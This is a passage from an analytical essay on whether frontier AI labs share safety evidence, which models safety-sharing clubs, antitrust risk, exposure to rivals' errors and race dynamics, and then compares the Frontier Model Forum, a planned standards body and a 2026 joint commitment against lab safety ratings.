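The antitrust exemption that has come closest to becoming law appears to be much narrower than one that would let labs agree to slow down. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. The effort is associated with Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and with sharing information about threats.

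Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill that would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. As their title suggests, the difficulty is uncertainty. Sharing a jailbreak is very likely legal already, but a company lawyer who is only fairly sure may still advise against it. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, is less worried, and argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

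The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities needs special protection, and published their unnamed answers in November in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption, and many thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. They differed mainly over whether existing law is enough without such guidance.

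One respondent thought a standard-setting organisation could probably handle safety under current law. Another wanted the government to regulate AI directly, because the major developers had shown they don't act in the public interest on their own. Among those who wanted guidance, such as business review letters, one warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that harm competition, and another had little confidence in today's antitrust agencies. Only one respondent was open to a formal exemption for explicit coordination, fearing a slippery slope without it.

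The experts also disagreed about whether safety should count at all. One thought the rule of reason could deal with legitimate cooperation. Another objected that courts and agencies would then have to weigh lost competition against greater safety, which the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably forbids and which the agencies have no expertise in doing. On this view, courts and agencies can approve safety work that doesn't suppress competition, which would include most sharing of flaws and fixes, but they can't approve a real slowdown merely because it makes people safer.

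The case for an antitrust exemption depends on what it covers. An exemption for sharing evidence would mostly confirm what is already legal, so its main benefit would be to reassure lawyers. If labs privately agreed to slow development, an exemption might be the only way to protect the agreement from lawsuits, but it would also allow the conduct that critics fear.

### What legal risk does to the club

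In Pin's model, legal risk is part of the link cost. Suppose that the cost of a link between two of the four labs is 0.03 for each of them, and that the fear of lawsuits raises it to 0.10. The less-informed labs still form a pair, but the well-informed labs stop sharing because a partner of equal quality is worth only 0.089 to each of them. The best-informed labs are the first to stop because they have the least to learn.

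Now suppose that Congress exempts the sharing of safety evidence and the additional 0.07 disappears:

| Arrangement | Each well-informed lab | Each less-informed lab | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With legal risk: 4 alone; 4 alone; and 1, 1 | −0.200 | −0.433 | −1.267 |
| With the exemption: 4, 4; and 1, 1 | −0.141 | −0.363 | −1.009 |
| All four together, with the exemption | −0.181 | −0.181 | −0.724 |

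The exemption leads the two well-informed labs to share information again, and the total improves by 0.258. The less-informed labs gain only because their own link costs less. Their squared error stays at 0.333, since the well-informed labs still have no reason to admit them. A single club of all four labs would improve the total by another 0.285, but the labs wouldn't form it.

This calculation assumes that each new partner adds the same legal risk. But some legal costs arise only once, such as the cost of drafting an agreement that any number of labs can sign. A one-off cost can stop a lab from sharing at all, but it doesn't affect how many partners the lab wants if it does share. An exemption that removed only one-off costs would therefore lead to new clubs without enlarging existing ones.

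Under the rule from the *Associated Press* case, excluding competitors also creates a legal risk. At a link cost of 0.03, each well-informed lab would admit the others if keeping them out exposed it to an expected loss of more than 0.04. At a link cost of 0.05, a similar threat would lead the two well-informed labs to stop sharing with each other, because a club of all four would give each of them −0.241, which is worse than the −0.200 each gets alone. The threat of lawsuits over exclusion can therefore widen the club only if the link cost is low, and an exemption for sharing would help to lower it.

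## What changes when one lab's safety protects the others

In the four-lab example so far, the well-informed labs would admit the others only to learn from them or to avoid lawsuits over excluding them. They might also admit them to protect themselves. If a less-informed lab releases a model that helps somebody start an epidemic, the well-informed labs' staff and customers will fall ill too, and governments may respond by restricting every lab. In Pin's model, a lab loses nothing when a lab outside its club makes a mistake, so this reason doesn't arise.

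### Club goods and public goods

Paul Samuelson gave economists their formal definition of a public good in 1954, as something whose use by one person "leads to no subtraction from any other individual's consumption" (quoted in Desmarais-Tremblay, *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*). A frost warning on the radio is an example, since a grower who listens to it doesn't use it up. Textbooks now add a second property, that nobody can keep others from benefiting. According to Desmarais-Tremblay, Richard Musgrave was the first to define public goods by both properties, in 1969.

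Many goods have the first property, at least up to a point, but not the second. Buchanan (1965), in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, asked how many people should share such a good, using a swimming pool as his example. Each new member lowers everyone else's fee but makes the pool more crowded. The club is the right size when the extra crowding from one more member just cancels out the saving. If the good never gets crowded, there is no such point, because a newcomer takes nothing away and can help to pay. Buchanan concludes that for a pure public good even a club of everybody is too small.

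Safety evidence is a club good in the sense that labs that have it can keep it from others, and a report on a jailbreak is as useful to each lab when six have it as when two do, apart from the risk of leaks. Pin's clubs stay small because links take resources, not because evidence loses value as more labs share it.

When a lab uses the evidence to fix its model, it lowers the risk for everyone an accident would have hurt, including labs that never saw the report. A club can therefore keep its evidence to itself, but it can't limit the resulting safety to its members. Its members also remain at risk from accidents at labs that lack the evidence.

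### Adding exposure to the four-lab example

Suppose that each lab loses β for every unit of every other lab's expected squared error, whether or not the two labs share anything. β is the lab's *exposure*. If β is 0.1, another lab's mistake hurts it a tenth as much as the same mistake of its own. A lab's payoff is now

−(its own error) − β × (the sum of the other three labs' errors) − its link costs.

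Pin has no such term, so the results below are not his.

Each error now counts once for the lab that makes it and β times for each of the other three, or 1 + 3β times in total. The gap between sorted and mixed pairs therefore grows from 0.222 to 0.222 × (1 + 3β), which is 0.356 when β is 0.2. Exposure makes the closed club more wasteful, and the waste would grow faster with β if there were more labs.

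But exposure also changes which pairing the well-informed labs prefer. Moving from sorted to mixed pairs raises each well-informed lab's error by 0.056 and lowers each less-informed lab's error by 0.167. For each well-informed lab, the errors of the other three labs therefore fall by 0.278 in total. It prefers mixed pairs when β × 0.278 is more than 0.056, or when β is above 0.2.

When links take few resources, a much lower exposure is enough to open the club. At a link cost of 0.02, each well-informed lab is 0.020 worse off in one club of all four than in sorted pairs, if β is zero. But the inclusive club lowers the other three labs' errors by 0.505, so the well-informed labs prefer it once β is above about 0.04. These are the figures at that link cost:

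| β | Each well-informed lab in sorted pairs | In mixed pairs | In one club of all four | Total lost by sorted pairs compared with one club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.131 | −0.187 | −0.151 | 0.365 |
| 0.04 | −0.162 | −0.207 | −0.162 | 0.428 |
| 0.1 | −0.209 | −0.237 | −0.178 | 0.523 |
| 0.2 | −0.287 | −0.287 | −0.205 | 0.680 |

So greater exposure increases everyone's loss from exclusion, but it also gives the well-informed labs a reason to end it. The worst case is an exposure just below the level at which they would do so. At a link cost of 0.05, they prefer the inclusive club only once β is above about 0.16. As β rises from zero to that point, they keep the others out and the total loss grows from 0.222 to about 0.37.

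A wider gap in knowledge makes the leaders more willing to pair with less-informed labs. If their precision were 40 instead of 4, they would prefer mixed pairs to sorted ones at any β above 0.019. A leader that knows so much loses little by giving up a well-informed partner, and it can prevent most of a less-informed lab's errors. A wider gap also weakened the earlier case for a closed club, which assumed that mistakes did more harm at the leading labs.

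Whether a leading lab prefers mixed pairs depends on whose mistakes it is exposed to. A strong model can do more damage than a weak one, so the lab may have more to fear from the other leader than from the less-informed labs. If it is exposed to the other leader's errors as much as to its own, it prefers mixed pairs only when its exposure to the less-informed labs is above 1/3. That threshold falls to 1/6 if it isn't exposed to the other leader at all.

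Nobody has measured β. For an epidemic or an attack on shared infrastructure, it could be quite high, since the damage doesn't depend much on whose model caused it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build the most advanced AI isn't in a competitor's own interest, partly because haste increases the risk of catastrophe. If the paper is right about catastrophes, a lab should want even its closest rivals to know how to avoid them. For everyday misuse, such as a chatbot helping somebody write a fraudulent email, β is probably close to zero.

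### When a rival's failure helps

Exposure can also be negative, because a lab can gain the customers who leave a competitor after an accident. In the earlier example of rivalry, labs withheld evidence because they gained r from a competitor's errors. That gain is a negative β. A lab's actual exposure is the damage it suffers from a competitor's errors minus what it gains from them. If a competitor's error does it 0.15 of damage per unit but brings it 0.20 in new business, β is −0.05.

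The relative strength of the two effects probably depends on the type of accident. When one lab's model gives dangerous medical advice, its customers may switch to another lab. After a catastrophe, customers may stop trusting all labs. The same lab could therefore have good reasons to warn its rivals about biological risks and to stay silent about a fault that would only embarrass them.

When β is negative, the factor 1 + 3β is below one, so exclusion appears less wasteful. At β = −1/3, the waste disappears because the other three labs gain whatever one lab loses by an error. This resembles the zero-sum trade that Allmis and colleagues studied, where exclusive clubs only changed who got the money. But the total includes only the labs' gains and losses. People hurt by an accident get nothing back when customers move to a competitor, so a low or negative β is a poor reason to think that society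 loses little.

### How the outsiders regroup

In Pin's model, the members of a club needn't care what the labs outside it do. With exposure they have to, which complicates the question of whether a club is stable. *On the effects of a common-pool resource on cooperation among firms* (2016) explains that Thrall and Lucas (1963) introduced games in which what a group can get depends on how everyone else is grouped. In such games, members considering leaving a group have to predict what the remaining members will do.

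*Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) describes three of the ways economists model that prediction. In the first, cautious members leave only if they would gain however the others regroup. In the second, optimistic members leave if they would gain under at least one regrouping. The third assumes that everyone left behind ends up alone.

In the four-lab example, suppose all four labs share one club at a link cost of 0.02, and the two well-informed labs consider leaving together. If they expect the other two to form a pair, they stay as long as β is above 0.039. If they expect the other two to work alone, each with an error of 0.5, leaving is more dangerous, so they stay as long as β is above 0.024. When β is between these values, the inclusive club is stable only if the well-informed labs expect the other two to work alone.

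Here the pessimistic prediction isn't very credible. The less-informed labs would each gain far more from pairing than the link costs them, so they would pair. But real labs might take months to negotiate a new agreement, and dangerous models could come out in the meantime. *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (2026) belongs to a strand of this work in which players who leave assign probabilities to what the others will do, instead of making a single prediction. If the well-informed labs thought that the others had an even chance of pairing, they would stay whenever β was above about 0.029.

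Pin's recursive procedure always produces a stable arrangement, but stability is no longer guaranteed when a lab's payoff also depends on labs outside its club. *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (2025) gives an example with three agents and no stable partition. If agents 1 and 3 pair up, 3 leaves for 2. Then 2 leaves 3 for 1, and 1 leaves 2 for 3. This doesn't happen in the four-lab example at a link cost of 0.02 and a β above 0.04, where no set of labs could gain by splitting off into other clubs. But it could happen among real labs with different exposures to each other, and a group whose membership kept changing would struggle to build trust.

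### When the least careful lab sets the danger

The calculations so far add up all the labs' errors. That makes sense if each lab's mistakes do separate damage. For some dangers, though, only the worst lab counts, just as a dike protects only as well as its lowest stretch.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, called this the weakest-link rule, under which everybody gets the smallest amount of a public good that anybody provides. He contrasted it with the best-shot rule, under which everybody gets the largest amount. Economists had usually assumed that everybody gets the sum of the individual amounts.

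Misuse often roughly follows the weakest-link rule. An attacker who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one model that will give it, and FAR.AI's tests showed that some leading models are far easier to jailbreak than others.

The two pairs in the sorted arrangement have errors of 0.111 and 0.333, so under the weakest-link rule the danger is 0.333. Another unit of precision would lower the danger to 0.25 if it went to the bottom pair, but would not change it if it went to the top pair. The best-informed lab in a club therefore protects itself most by informing the lab with the worst safeguards, and that lab will often be outside the club.

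Admitting outsiders one at a time can increase the danger. If the two well-informed labs admit one of the others, the last lab is left alone, as it was when links became easier to form. The danger to everyone then rises from 0.333 to 0.5, even though the three members know more than before. If they admit both, the danger falls to 0.091.

But a club shouldn't always tell the least-informed lab first, because a lab whose model can't help with an attack isn't a weak link for that attack, however poor its safeguards. If only the strongest model has some dangerous ability, the danger depends on that model's developer alone. The club could sensibly start with the labs whose models can already do the harm, beginning with the lab whose model attackers would find easiest to use, and then tell the labs whose models are about to reach that point. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states competing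 over a risky technology, suggests that there may sometimes be time to work in this order. It finds that when the competitors are only moderately adversarial, or the one behind isn't very capable, the one behind doesn't use the technology unless it catches up.

A lab may also have poor safeguards because it doesn't want to spend money on them or annoy its customers, and sending it more evidence won't change that. The weakest-link rule gives the other labs a reason to offer help, but the weakest lab may still have no reason to use it.

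Free-riding should also differ between the two rules. A contributor who cuts back under the weakest-link rule may lower the total for everybody, including itself, while under the best-shot rule it can rely on whoever contributes most. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this by having people contribute in turn. As predicted, free-riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule.

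For labs, finding a flaw is closer to best-shot, because one good report is enough for everybody. Fixing it is closer to weakest-link, because attackers can target any lab that hasn't fixed it. If the experiments carry over to labs, labs would be more willing to install known fixes than to pay for the research that discovers them. They may well not carry over, because people in an experiment know which rule applies, while a lab may not know whether it is the weakest link.

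### Publishing instead of admitting

A lab that wants others to be safer can publish what it knows without letting them join its club. Pin's model can't represent this, because every link in it needs the consent of both labs, takes effort from both, and carries messages in both directions. Publishing sends information one way, and writing up a finding takes about as much effort for two readers as for forty.

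If the two well-informed labs stay in their pair but publish their combined findings, each less-informed lab has the prior, the published findings (with a precision of 8) and its own signal, so its error falls from 0.333 to 0.1. At a link cost of 0.02, the less-informed labs would also stop sharing with each other, since a partner would lower the error by only another 0.009. If β is zero, the total payoff would be −0.462 before the cost of publishing, compared with −0.604 for the best division into clubs at the same link cost. Publishing is therefore better for the four labs as long as it costs them less than about 0.14 in total.

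Each well-informed lab gains 0.467 × β from the publication. At β = 0.02, which is too low for them to admit the others, this is 0.009, and they would publish if each lost less than that by doing so. So publication can help when exposure is too low to open the club. At zero exposure the labs gain nothing from publishing, so even a small loss would stop them, and at negative exposure they would rather not publish.

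Exposure also affects whether readers can believe what a lab publishes. Pin's argument for honesty applies to members of a clique, who all see the same reports, and doesn't cover readers who report nothing back. But a lab with positive exposure has its own reason to be accurate, because misled readers make larger errors and some of the damage falls on the lab. A lab that profits from its rivals' errors has the opposite incentive, and readers would be right to check its claims.

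Each of the two leaders may still wait for the other to publish, because both gain equally whoever does the work. Musgrave noted in a 1939 footnote that when many people pay for a public service, one of them can pay less without noticeably reducing it. This problem should be milder for frontier labs because there are few of them. If only two labs know about a danger and one stays silent, its silence makes a large difference, and the other lab will probably notice.

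The main drawback of publishing is that attackers can read what is published. Publishing works well for warnings, test methods and fixes, but badly for a jailbreak that still works. In that case, a lab in the club could privately warn an outside lab and ask for nothing in return. This creates one more copy that could leak, but the labs don't have to negotiate a full agreement or share everything else the club knows. For a danger that follows the weakest-link rule, a few such warnings to the right labs could achieve most of what admitting them to the club would.

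### Could better information make labs less careful?

All of this assumes that labs with better information cause fewer accidents, but they might use it to take more risks instead. Two well-known models of technology races seem to support this objection, since in both, information can increase the danger.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everybody. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e is the enmity between them. When e is 1, a team finds a rival's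 success as bad as a disaster.

The teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity e | Range of capability μ | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

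The danger is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak reduces safety to keep up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind reduces it too. When every team's capability is known and enmity is 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3. Whether the danger is greater when teams know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the enmity and on how much capability matters.

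*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of this set-up for two states developing a military technology, but adds luck. The state with the better score no longer always wins, and its chance of winning depends on a parameter m, called decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time at m = 6 and about 88% of the time at m = 20.

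They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small gain from cutting corners is more likely to bring victory. It is safer for each state to know only its own capability when decisiveness is high, but public knowledge is safer when it is lower, because a state that can see it is far behind has little reason to take risks. In their main numerical example, the switch comes at about m = 6. As in the earlier model, states that know nobody's capability are never in more danger than states that know only their own.

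One of their historical examples is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union boasted about its missiles, the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the United States built quickly. By 1961, when it learned of its mistake, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example fits the model, but the authors chose it to illustrate their argument, not to test it.

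*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) also supports the idea that news of a rival's lead can be dangerous. People played a race of at least five rounds in which they could develop a technology safely or unsafely. The unsafe option was faster but added to a risk that the players themselves bore, and they turned to it when they fell behind. Unlike that private risk, an AI accident could hurt everybody.

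In both models, teams receive information only about capability. They have nothing to learn about preventing a disaster, because every team already knows exactly how much safety it gets for each bit of performance it gives up. The models therefore don't show that sharing jailbreaks or fixes would make labs less careful. They do apply to test results for unreleased AI systems, which are evidence about both safety and capability. A club that shares such results might reassure a lab that nobody is close behind, or alarm it by showing that a rival is. This is a reason to report a system's dangers without its overall performance, where the two can be separated.

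#### What happens when labs learn about safety itself

A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how safety evidence could affect a race (the change and its results are not theirs). Suppose there are two teams, e and μ both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so there is a disaster half the time.

Suppose first that the teams learn of a fix that adds 0.2 to safety without reducing performance, such as a filter that another lab has already tested. Each team then gives up 0.3 of its performance for safety instead of 0.5, and its total safety is still 0.5. The teams use the whole improvement to go faster, so the danger stays the same.

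Suppose the teams instead learn how to get 40% more safety for each unit of performance they give up, perhaps through better test methods. They still give up 0.5 of their performance, because giving up less would now lose them more safety than it used to. Their safety therefore rises to 0.7, and the chance of a disaster falls from 50% to 30%.

The effect of sharing safety evidence depends on what the evidence does. People who feel better protected take more risks, which economists call *risk compensation*. In a race between labs, this can completely cancel out a safety improvement that requires no extra caution. It doesn't cancel out the benefit of evidence that makes caution more effective, at least in this simple model. Real evidence probably does some of both. A lab could also learn that a danger is greater than it thought, and become more careful.

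The teams in the model also care only about winning and avoiding one great disaster. A real lab that has to satisfy customers, insurers or a regulator may do a fixed amount of testing whatever it learns, and a fix that took it no effort would then make it safer. Nobody seems to know how much of any safety improvement real labs would give up to move faster.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model from November, labs divide their computing power among serving customers, making their AI more capable and making it safer. Safety knowledge lowers the danger of development, while greater capability increases it. A 1% risk of catastrophe per month adds up to about 11% over a year. If shared evidence halved the monthly risk and nothing else changed, the yearly risk would be just under 6%.

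Labs with better safeguards might also train their next models sooner. In the model, the danger from an AI system in use builds up month by month, while the danger from training a stronger one builds up with each gain in capability. A lab that moves faster spends fewer months with each system but has less time to learn before the next step. A delay therefore reduces the risk only if the benefit of the extra time to learn outweighs the danger of the extra months of use.

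#### More responsible labs, less care from each

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' basic model, only the winner's safety matters. When they let the loser's safety count as well, as it would if both sides ran dangerous tests, the race becomes more dangerous. Each side then determines only part of the risk, so it gets less safety for each bit of performance it gives up, and it gives up less. When neither side knows anybody's capability and enmity is 0.9, both choose a safety level 45% lower if both sides' safety counts equally than if only the winner's does, unless they would otherwise have chosen full safety.

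This is consistent with the four-lab example, in which exposure to other labs' mistakes led the well-informed labs to share more, because the two results are about different decisions. When one lab's safety protects the others, each lab has more reason to share information, since sharing takes few resources and makes the other labs less dangerous. But it has no more reason to slow down, which could lose it the race and would mostly benefit others. Labs could therefore share their evidence generously and still each be less careful than the others would like.

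A leader might deal with both problems by attaching a condition to what it shares. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the lagging competitor agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, because each side would lose by breaking it. When the rewards for leading are high, whether the pact works depends on how far apart the competitors are. A leading lab could require a recipient to install a fix before its next release. A partner can test whether the fix is in place, and installing it leaves the recipient less room to use the improvement to move faster. A promise to slow down would be harder to check, and it would bring back the antitrust problems of a joint slowdown.

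## Whether real groups of labs are sorted by safety knowledge

The waste in Pin's model matters in practice only if the labs that know most about safety end up together. If they do, we would expect the members of a sharing group to know more about safety than the labs outside it, and some labs with strong models to want to join but be refused. We would also expect the labs left outside to form a second club, since they too gain from sharing with the best partners still available.

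### Who belongs to which group

Three groups of US companies are large or prominent enough to test this on. The last has two names. The White House called it an accord on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, while Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* uses the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

| Group | Companies | Date | What the companies do |
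|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; later Amazon and Meta | July 2023; May 2024 | Share safety evidence, and develop good practice |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Set standards |
| Joint Commitment | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 29 September 2026 | Make pledges |

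Only the Frontier Model Forum shares safety evidence. Its *FMF Information Sharing* describes a mandate to connect industry, civil society and government, but only member firms signed the March 2025 agreement.

The Standards Authority grew out of a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a US organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks had begun before Amodei published his essay on pacing AI development.

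The three labs first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they decided to go ahead alone after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Their model is FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, and they seem not to have launched by early December.

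*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of that article by 李, describes the planned work in more detail. The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should run tests itself. Of these tasks, incident reporting comes closest to sharing evidence. If the reports went to every member, the Authority would become a sharing group as well as a standards body.

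The Joint Commitment is further from sharing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A company can keep these promises about how it runs itself without telling a competitor anything. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves open other questions about governing frontier AI. The White House is considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

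Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the only companies in all three groups. They are also the three that used the Forum to exchange information about distillation and that were working together on safety in September. Pin's model puts each lab in exactly one club, so it doesn't describe overlapping groups like these. But if anything resembles his club of the best informed, it is probably these three labs within the Forum rather than the whole Forum.

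### Do the members know more?

Nobody outside the labs can measure how much each one knows about safety, so the usual substitute is a rating of its safety practices. For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The evidence came from public documents and an optional questionnaire for the companies. The scores use the American grade-point scale, on which 4 is an A and 1 is a D.

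SaferAI, a French non-profit, publishes narrower ratings of how well a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks. Its July 2025 ratings are percentages of what it considers good practice.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI | Forum | Authority | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 35% | Yes | Founder | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 33% | Yes | Founder | Yes |
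| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 20% | Yes | Founder | Yes |
| xAI | 1.17 | 18% | No | No | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | 1.12 | Not rated | No | No | No |
| Meta | 1.10 | 22% | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek (China) | 1.02 | Not rated | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.98 | Not rated | No | No | No |

The Authority's founders are the three highest-scoring of the eight companies rated by the Future of Life Institute. Three companies picked at random would have a 1 in 56 chance of being the top three. The Forum's membership follows the scores less closely. Its four rated members average 2.04 and the four non-members 1.07, but the whole difference comes from the same three labs. Meta, the fourth rated member, scores about the same as xAI and the Chinese companies.

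SaferAI's ratings don't single out the same three labs, since Google is slightly behind Meta and only just ahead of xAI. In FAR.AI's attacks in 2026, Google's model was also much easier to jailbreak than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. So the evidence is fairly consistent that Anthropic and OpenAI belong at the top, but mixed for Google.

All of these ratings are weak proxies for precision, because they depend mostly on what a company publishes and promises. A lab that tests thoroughly and says little will score badly. Only one of the Future of Life Institute's six areas, risk assessment, is closely related to knowledge of dangers, and a lab can lose points in the others for reasons such as its corporate structure. The Institute also discusses the Forum's sharing agreement when it assesses how companies report incidents, so membership may raise a company's grade a little, which would make the comparison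 partly circular. Neither organisation rated Amazon or Microsoft, which make up a third of the Forum.

Forecasts would be a better measure. Before a dangerous-capability test, each lab could predict the score of a model that none of them had built, and someone could record each prediction's error. If one lab's typical error were 5 percentage points and another's 10, the first lab's precision would be four times as high. Members of a club could do this with little risk, since a forecast reveals no jailbreaks and few trade secrets.

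### Labs that are kept out and labs that stay out

A lab outside the group may have asked to join and been refused, or it may never have wanted to join. Pin's account is about labs that want to join, and a membership list alone doesn't show which outsiders did.

Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists the conditions for joining. A firm must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, disclose how it evaluates and reduces those risks, and have review processes that could delay or stop a release. It must also support outside safety research. It must take part in the Forum's workshops and activities and help fund its work for at least three years.

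Members of Pin's clubs want to know how much a newcomer could teach them. The Forum instead asks a firm to show that it takes safety seriously. Firms that do probably know more about safety, but the Forum judges willingness to contribute by money and attendance, so a firm could meet every condition and bring very little evidence.

A lab less than a year behind the leaders can meet the Frontier Model Forum's capability condition, because the Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least twelve months. The Forum says it chose an expansive definition to include more parties that could contribute. A club trying to admit only the best-informed labs would choose a narrower one.

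There is no public list of firms that applied to the Forum, so the prediction about refusals is very hard to test. The absence of known refusals isn't much evidence against it, because a firm that expects to be refused may never apply, and members can discourage an applicant without any formal decision.

#### Meta's refusal

Meta is the clearest case of a lab that declined to take part, although what it declined was coordination on standards and pace. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported on 14 September that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had advised President Trump against the standards body. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), Zuckerberg wrote on X the next day that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely at its own pace. He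 said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe and secure, and added, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would."

Zuckerberg repeated this position in an interview with the journalist Joanna Stern. "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination," he said, adding that a lab which sees problems should take the time it needs internally. Stern (2026), in *Exclusive Mark Zuckerberg interview*, summarizes his view as being that every AI company can police itself. The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him as seeing "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right".

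His argument works best for accidents that harm the lab responsible, and less well for those that harm other labs or the public, unless a court makes the lab pay for the damage.

None of this is a rejection of sharing safety evidence. Zuckerberg was answering calls for a slowdown, and Meta belongs to the Forum, whose members are all party to its sharing agreement. Two weeks after his post, Meta also signed the Joint Commitment, which is consistent with his position because each company commits to controlling its own models.

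The Information's September report, as 李 relays it, adds that the Authority's planners did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) in the first round of evaluations. Models from these developers could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. The planners had also not decided who could become a member. A lab left out of the evaluations misses a benefit but also avoids a burden, and it does not lose access to anyone's evidence.

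So Meta had opposed the body before anyone reported that its models would be left out. That opposition is enough to explain Meta's absence, whatever the founders wanted.

#### Better candidates for exclusion

Cohere, a Canadian developer, has complained about being left out. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American labs of forming a cartel and wrote that the dispute is over who writes the guardrails and "who gets to participate". 李 reports a similar worry within the industry that the Authority could become a barrier to entry and leave open-weight developers with no part in writing the standards. These complaints are about having a say over rules, which a lab could have without receiving safety evidence, or the reverse.

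xAI may be the most interesting case. Elon Musk supported Amodei's call to pace development, and his company signed the Joint Commitment. It isn't in the Forum, though, and the reports on the Authority name only three founders. If xAI wanted to join either group and the members refused, that would be good evidence for Pin's account, because it is a lab with strong models and poor safety ratings. But there is no public sign that xAI applied.

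Chinese labs belong to none of the three groups. The Forum's published conditions don't mention nationality, and the best Chinese developers might well meet its capability requirement. There is no public evidence that any of them applied, and it would be surprising if one had. The American labs have used the Forum to defend themselves against Chinese companies that copy their models, which makes those companies look more like a shared threat than possible partners.

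Chinese developers have joined looser arrangements with American ones. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, along with fifteen other companies, including all six members of the Forum. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks but, as with the Joint Commitment, weren't obliged to share evidence with competitors.

### Is there a second club?

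A second club, formed by less-informed labs, should be easier to find than the first. In the four-lab example, the less-informed labs still paired up at link costs that stopped the leaders from sharing. So if the Forum exists because the best-informed labs find sharing worthwhile, the labs outside it should be even keener to share with each other.

No group of outsiders is known to exchange safety evidence as the Forum's members do, but there are a few candidates. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, signed safety commitments under a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models and be more open about risks, which is again a pledge rather than an exchange of evidence. In July 2026, technology companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to promote safety and security, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join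 to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). It would count as a second club if its members were mainly frontier developers outside the Forum and told each other about flaws in their models before telling anyone else.

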